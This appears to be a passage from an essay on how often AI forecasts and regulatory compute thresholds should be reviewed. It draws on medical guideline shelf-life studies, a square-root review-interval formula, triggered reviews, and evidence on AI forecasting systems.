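Whether a statement lasts 15 days or several years depends mostly on what kind of statement it is. A description of the best current test scores can become wrong with the next model release, while a claim about a major unmet challenge usually lasts longer. Even so, OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the 2021 report, so with a five-year schedule, anyone who relied on the study alone would have had no assessment of it for years.

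### Planned adaptation and its record

Some researchers argue that a law should include plans for its own revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, use "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules when knowledge improves and also take steps to produce that knowledge. A review date alone isn't enough, because reviewers will have little new to consider if nobody has collected the relevant evidence beforehand. McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few clear examples.

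Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The EPA completed reviews of the standards for fine particles and soot in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 and 2024. The average gap was 7.4 years, about 50% longer than the law allows. Four of the five reviews after 1987 tightened the standards, and the 2020 review left them unchanged.

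The record suggests that scheduled reviews can lead to real revisions, although regulators may be late. It is weaker evidence that the deadline caused the revisions, since new research on air pollution might have led to changes anyway. Campaign groups also sued the agency over missed deadlines, so a review clause that nobody could enforce would probably have worked less well.

A sunset clause is stricter, because a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of those two was the power the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When it came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress ended the bulk collection.

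Lawmakers had to vote both times, but they made a major change to that power only when they had important new information. That fits McCray and colleagues' view that producing knowledge matters as much as scheduling a review.

A deadline can also speed up a revision, as the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act show. Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The process took eight months, which is quick for EU legislation, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

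The amending law postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She would have preferred a looser law because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint about the delay.

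### The case for slow review

Companies need to know which rules will apply when they finish a model. Erben and colleagues estimate that training runs take two to six months, and planning starts earlier. If a regulator lowered the threshold during a run, the developer might have to carry out tests it had not budgeted for. That risk is a good reason to give notice before lowering a threshold, but a much weaker reason not to raise one, because an increase mostly removes duties.

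*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute as a measure for now, though an imperfect one. It argues that benchmarks would create more legal uncertainty than compute because they saturate and change too often to be relied on alone. It would still let companies use a capability test as an alternative.

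Reviews also take staff away from enforcement. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models at the end of 2026, each person would have about two models to follow, in addition to any work on revising the rules. But the small staff is also a reason to review the threshold soon, because raising it to 10^26 would cut the median to 24 models and free far more time than one review would take.

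Each review gives companies and governments another chance to lobby. France and Germany openly wanted a higher threshold to help local firms, and a review every six months would give them two chances a year to push for it. Infrequent reviews only partly protect against this, since the 2026 amendments came two years before the Act's first four-year report was due. Organized groups can lobby at any time, and with a scheduled public review, everyone else at least knows when to take part.

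### The case for speed

The strongest practical reason to update a threshold quickly is that an outdated one makes regulators study the wrong models. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, checking how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient algorithms have become. They would also let regulators start a review early after an unexpected advance. For the longer term, they tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that follows the evidence continuously, because a committee that meets occasionally may miss a trend.

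Quick updates to thresholds are easier to predict if regulators announce their method in advance. Erben and colleagues propose publishing the range in which future thresholds are likely to fall, based on the growth of training runs. Regulators who review thresholds every six months would set each one for training runs about twice as large as current ones, assuming the usual growth rate. Companies could then plan for changing thresholds much as they plan for a tax rate that rises with inflation.

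The published range would also be a forecast, so it could be wrong. If growth suddenly slowed, a threshold that kept doubling every six months would soon be too high to cover any new model. Regulators would therefore have to check the actual size of training runs before each increase, which is much less work than reopening the whole law.

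## How to choose a review interval

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, while the European Commission has to review the whole AI Act every four years. To choose an interval, a planner needs to know how quickly the underlying forecast goes out of date, what a review costs, and how much harm an outdated forecast does before the next review. Since 2001, medical researchers have measured how long their own advice stays current, and their methods would work for technology forecasts too.

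### Shelf life in medicine

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question and combines their results. Doctors keep relying on it while new evidence accumulates, much as planners keep relying on a forecast. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures and looked for signs that each needed updating. These signs included new information about harm and a main result that gained or lost statistical significance or changed in size by at least half.

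The median review lasted 5.5 years before such a sign appeared. But 23% lasted less than two years, 15% less than one, and 7% were already out of date when published. Reviews of heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews. Reviews whose original studies had conflicting results went out of date at about twice the rate of the rest. The researchers made these judgements without specialists in each subject, who might have set a different standard.

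Official guidelines for doctors last about as long. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) examined 17 American guidelines. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't decide about the last. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines are outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and they recommended checking every three years. A planner who waited for the median shelf life to pass would by then have an even chance of using an expired forecast.

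Advice expires sooner when the evidence changes quickly. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, kept 26 guidelines on COVID-19 under constant review from March 2020. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) found that the median recommendation lasted 739 days, compared with about five years for NICE's ordinary guidelines. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days, and those about other treatments, such as help with breathing, lasted 775. These figures partly reflect editors' decisions. The researchers estimated that a quarter of all the recommendations expired between day 739 and day 781, so NICE probably withdrew many of them together.

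### Survival analysis for forecasts

All three studies used survival analysis, a set of methods for estimating how long things last when some have not yet ended. To apply it to forecasts, a research group would record when it made each forecast and when a newer one first differed from it by more than an agreed amount. A difference of 10 percentage points would match the example limit of 0.01 for staleness loss.

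Suppose the group has ten forecasts. Two expire at three months, which leaves 80%. Another two are only three months old, so the group drops them from the later steps. At six months, two of the remaining six expire, and the surviving share falls to 80% × 4/6 = 53%. At nine months, one of the remaining four expires, and the share falls to 53% × 3/4 = 40%. The median shelf life is therefore nine months. If the group had counted the two young forecasts as survivors, it would have put the final share at 50% and overestimated how long its forecasts last.

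Technology forecasts raise some difficulties that medical reviews don't. Surveys are often far apart, so it may be uncertain when a forecast expired. The 2022 survey's chance of human-level AI by 2047 passed the 0.01 limit at an unknown point in the 14 months before the next survey. Many AI forecasts can also expire together when one strong model comes out, unlike reviews of different diseases. And if each new forecast repeats the old one's mistake, as the solar projections did, the old forecast will seem to last far longer than it should.

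### A simple formula

A simplified model, made for illustration, shows how to turn a rate of ageing into an interval. Suppose staleness loss starts at zero after each review and grows by r every month. A review costs c, and each unit of loss costs k per month. If reviews are T months apart, the average loss between them is rT/2, so the average monthly cost is

c/T + krT/2.

A longer interval makes reviews cheaper per month but lets more loss build up. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

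T = √(2c/(kr)).

The engineer Ford W. Harris derived the same kind of square-root formula in 1913 to work out how much stock a factory should order at a time.

Suppose a review costs $20,000 and k is $1 million, so that using a forecast 10 points out of date costs $10,000 a month. If r is 0.0025, the forecast typically moves 5 points in one month and 10 points in four. The best interval is √(40,000/2,500) = 4 months, and the total cost is $10,000 a month. The loss just before each review is 0.01, so the example limit is exactly right here, but it would be too strict or too lax with other costs.

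The exact interval doesn't matter much. Reviewing every two months or every eight would cost $12,500 a month, only 25% more than the minimum. A planner could misjudge r by a factor of four and still do fairly well. This helps because k is hard to estimate too. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) study the same trade-off for companies whose AI models grow outdated as their data change. They list the cost of poor performance relative to the cost of retraining among the main difficulties. They also prove an upper limit on how many times retraining can be worthwhile over a given period. When that limit is below one, the company should keep the old model.

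### When the trend is wrong

Staleness loss grows steadily if news is as likely to push the forecast up as down. If the forecaster has the trend wrong, the errors all go in the same direction and add up faster. With an error of d per month, the forecast is wrong by dt after t months and the loss is d²t². The average monthly cost becomes c/T + kd²T²/3, which is lowest when

T = ∛(3c/(2kd²)).

With the same costs and an error of 2 points a month, the best interval is 4.2 months. The table shows both versions if the same changes happen in half or a quarter of the time.

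| Pace of change | r per month | Best interval | d per month | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0025 | 4.0 months | 2 points | 4.2 months |
| Twice as fast | 0.005 | 2.8 months | 4 points | 2.7 months |
| Four times as fast | 0.01 | 2.0 months | 8 points | 1.7 months |

When the pace of change doubles, the best review interval gets about 30 to 37% shorter, not half as long. Reviews cost as much as before, so it makes sense to accept a somewhat larger loss before paying for the next one.

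When the trend is wrong, doubling the best review interval raises the total cost by 67%, while halving it raises the cost by 42%. Someone who suspects the trend is wrong but can't measure the error should therefore review early.

The formula assumes that each review corrects the current figure but leaves the trend unchanged. If the reviewers also correct the trend, d falls and they can wait longer before the next review. Correcting the trend is essential for a forecast about a distant date, as the solar projections showed.

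Retailers have enough data to find the best interval by experiment. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that retraining every three to four weeks worked best for Walmart's daily sales, and every eight to ten weeks for the weekly sales of online shops. When the models forecast a range of outcomes as well as a central value, the best intervals fell to about two weeks for Walmart and four for the online shops. If AI forecasts behave similarly, their ranges will need revisiting more often than their medians.

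### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whatever has happened since the last one. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that this can waste money if the field changes slowly and come too late if it changes quickly. They propose checking whether a guideline needs updating before paying for a full update.

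Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, had a policy of updating every review every two years. But Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* that 64% of its 8,477 reviews had never been updated, and that the median gap between updates of the others was almost five years. Many of the missing updates may have been unnecessary. According to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, only 3 to 9% of Cochrane's updates changed a review's results and conclusions.

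A triggered review starts in response to an event. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compared triggered and fixed-interval retraining on data that arrived in batches. One method retrained the model when its estimated staleness cost passed a threshold, and another retrained it at a fixed interval. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis chose the threshold and interval that worked best on the first quarter of the data. They also tested a standard method that retrained the model whenever the data seemed to have changed, regardless of cost. The table shows how much more each method cost than the best schedule possible with hindsight.

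| Data | Threshold | Fixed interval | Alarm | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 286% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 86% | 141% |
| Forest types | 26% | 38% | 74% | 189% |

The threshold did much better than the fixed interval on electricity prices and somewhat better on forest types. The two did about equally well on flight delays, where the changes seem to follow a regular cycle. The alarm did badly because it went off too often. On electricity prices it triggered 20 retrainings, when two or three would have been enough. Regol and colleagues report the same problem with such alarms when retraining is expensive.

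These results probably overstate how well triggers would work for technology forecasts. The threshold method relied on correct answers that were available soon after each prediction, but nobody will know for years whether a forecast about 2040 was right.

Triggers help most when change comes in jumps. Suppose that about once every ten months, news adds 0.025 to the staleness loss, equivalent to a move of about 16 points. The average growth is still 0.0025 a month, so a review every four months still costs $10,000 a month in total. Now suppose someone spends $1,000 a month monitoring for such news and orders a full review only after finding some. The reviews cost an average of $2,000 a month, and the loss that builds up before each monthly check costs $1,250, for a total of $4,250 a month including monitoring. More than one false alarm every three and a half months would cancel the saving.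 Perfectly steady change would also cancel it, because the trigger would then prompt a review every four months anyway and the monitoring would be wasted.

Combining triggers with scheduled reviews is safer, because a trigger can't detect a change in something nobody thought to measure. In the same example, a compulsory full review every year would add at most $1,700 a month and limit the damage from a missed change. NICE did both for its COVID-19 guidelines. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and checked the progress of relevant trials every month, but rewrote a recommendation only when they found a reason to.

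### Which triggers to use

An outcome outside a forecast's 80% range is an obvious reason to review the forecast, but a planner who follows several forecasts will see this often, because even a perfectly calibrated 80% range misses one outcome in five. With five independent forecasts, there is a 67% chance that at least one outcome falls outside its range and a 26% chance that at least two do. One miss could therefore prompt a quick check, and two could prompt a full review. A planner need not wait for the forecast's deadline. AI passed the top of the expert panel's FrontierMath range for the end of 2027 more than a year early, which was reason enough to redo the forecast.

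A saturated benchmark is a poor trigger for a review if people need time to build its replacement, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its simulated networks. A score of 50% would be an earlier warning. On an S-curve that rises from 5% to 20% in a year, going from 50% to 90% takes about 17 months. If progress then becomes twice as fast, it takes eight or nine months, which still leaves time to build a new test.

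A changed doubling time should also prompt a review. For example, a forecast that still assumes AI time horizons double every seven months is worth reviewing, because that figure lies outside the confidence interval of METR's newer estimate. Reviewers should check whether the measurement has changed too, as it did when METR expanded its set of tasks.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that correspond more directly to what planners care about. One is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, they suggest that planners reconsider any scenario in which advanced AI arrives late. Automation of research is hard to define and measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold, so planners would do well to combine it with a simpler measure, though simple measures such as compute triggers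 also have gaps.

### The time it takes to act

Like the surveys of AI researchers, medical reviews are already partly out of date when they are published. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median delay of eight months between the last search for evidence and publication. This delay explains much of the early expiry that Shojania and colleagues observed. Only 4% of their reviews showed a sign of being outdated within a year of the last search, compared with 15% within a year of publication.

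More frequent reviews can't remove the delay. Suppose the planner in the first example needs six months to publish a new forecast and change the plan. The delay adds $15,000 a month to the cost of staleness, bringing the total to $25,000 a month. Reviewing every two months instead of every four would raise the total to $27,500, because the extra reviews cost more than they save. Cutting the delay to three months would lower it to $17,500. The best interval in this example is four months whatever the delay. When the trend is wrong, however, old forecasts do so much more harm that a six-month delay would shorten the best interval from 4.2 months to about 2.5.

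NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update after finding a reason for one. McFarlane and colleagues think it helped that NICE could call on a standing panel of experts and reuse other organizations' data. Governments will often need longer. A new EU compute threshold, for example, can take six months to come into force, so it should suit the models expected by then. If a forecast's shelf life is shorter than the time needed to act on it, no review schedule can keep the loss below the limit, and the plan would have to include adjustments that take effect automatically.

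### What AI forecasting systems change

AI systems can search the news and produce a forecast cheaply. If a review cost $200 instead of $20,000, the best interval in the first example would fall from four months to about 12 days. But if changing the plan still costs $20,000, the planner should use the AI's forecasts for monitoring and change the plan only when the forecasts have moved far enough to justify the expense.

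AI systems may now forecast about as well as the best people, though this is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Later in 2026, the institute announced that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters".

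Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what that comparison means. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, when the forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions concern sports, weather or financial data, where quick access to figures matters more than judgement. An AI system can also copy a prediction market. When GPT-4.5 saw market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

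Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. Metaculus's professional forecasters have beaten AI systems by wide margins in its quarterly contests, which is stronger evidence. However, the results published by May 2026 covered contests that ended in mid-2025, so they excluded the newest models.

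The July 2024 baseline may be a fair comparison for a planner, since people who work alone and rarely update are much like the respondents to a yearly survey. An AI forecast can also be useful without matching a fresh human one. If a new AI forecast's expected loss is 0.01 higher than a fresh human forecast's, and the human forecast's expected loss rises by 0.0025 a month, a new AI forecast will be better once the human one is more than four months old.

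### Models that keep their first guess

This argument assumes that an AI system does update its forecasts. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the news from January to March 2026 to models trained before then. The models could search articles up to the simulated date and revise their answers to 330 questions at any time. In early trials, two of the models made forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the date, so the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update.

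GPT-5.5 did best, with the right answer as its top choice on 24.8% of questions. The models had to come up with the possible answers themselves, which made the task harder. Without the new articles, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%. When the researchers asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, it scored 31.2%. Revising its old forecasts therefore gave it only about half the improvement that asking afresh did. Some of the gap may have arisen because the fresh test let it focus on one question at a time.

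In another experiment, Goel and colleagues isolated the effect of a bad start by giving five models the same poor initial forecasts, taken from the weakest of the five. At the end, all five models still scored below zero, which is the score for making no prediction. Several had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. The models had information showing that their predictions were scoring badly, but they didn't change them enough. The researchers also saw models treat their own earlier notes as established fact.

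The notes are worth keeping, because all three models tested did worse without a memory. Their notes sometimes kept them from overreacting when a search found only weak evidence. A planner could get one forecast from a system that has the old forecast and notes, and another from a system that has neither. A large difference between the two would be a simple trigger for human review. Stronger models have come out since the study, and they may be better at revising forecasts.

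### Does frequent revision add noise and cost credibility?

Frequent revision can make a forecast fluctuate for no good reason. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, warns that unstable forecasts disrupt plans and lose people's trust. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when markets swung towards expecting US interest rates to stop rising. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, which proved correct.

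Averaging the old and new forecasts can reduce the noise without the risk of waiting. Suppose each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true chance drifts at the rate in the first example. After a week, the best estimate gives the new forecast 55% of the weight and the old one 45%. The new forecast's share rises to 67% after a month and 83% after four months. A planner who reviews weekly should adjust only partway toward each new forecast, while one who reviews three times a year should rely mostly on the new one.

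Zanotti's results also suggest changing the forecasting method less often than the forecast. He tested ten methods on three large datasets, mostly of retail sales, and found that retraining less often left the forecasts as stable or made them more stable. A model can still use each week's new data between retrainings. An AI forecasting group could likewise publish new dates every quarter but change its model once a year, unless it found a serious mistake. Readers could then tell more easily whether a date had moved because of new evidence or a new method.

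Revising a forecast can damage the forecasters' credibility, especially when newspapers report each revision as a change of mind. Forecasters can limit the damage by stating wide ranges, announcing review dates in advance and explaining each change. The risk is a weak reason to keep publishing a number they no longer believe, because readers will eventually compare it with what happened, as critics did with the solar projections.
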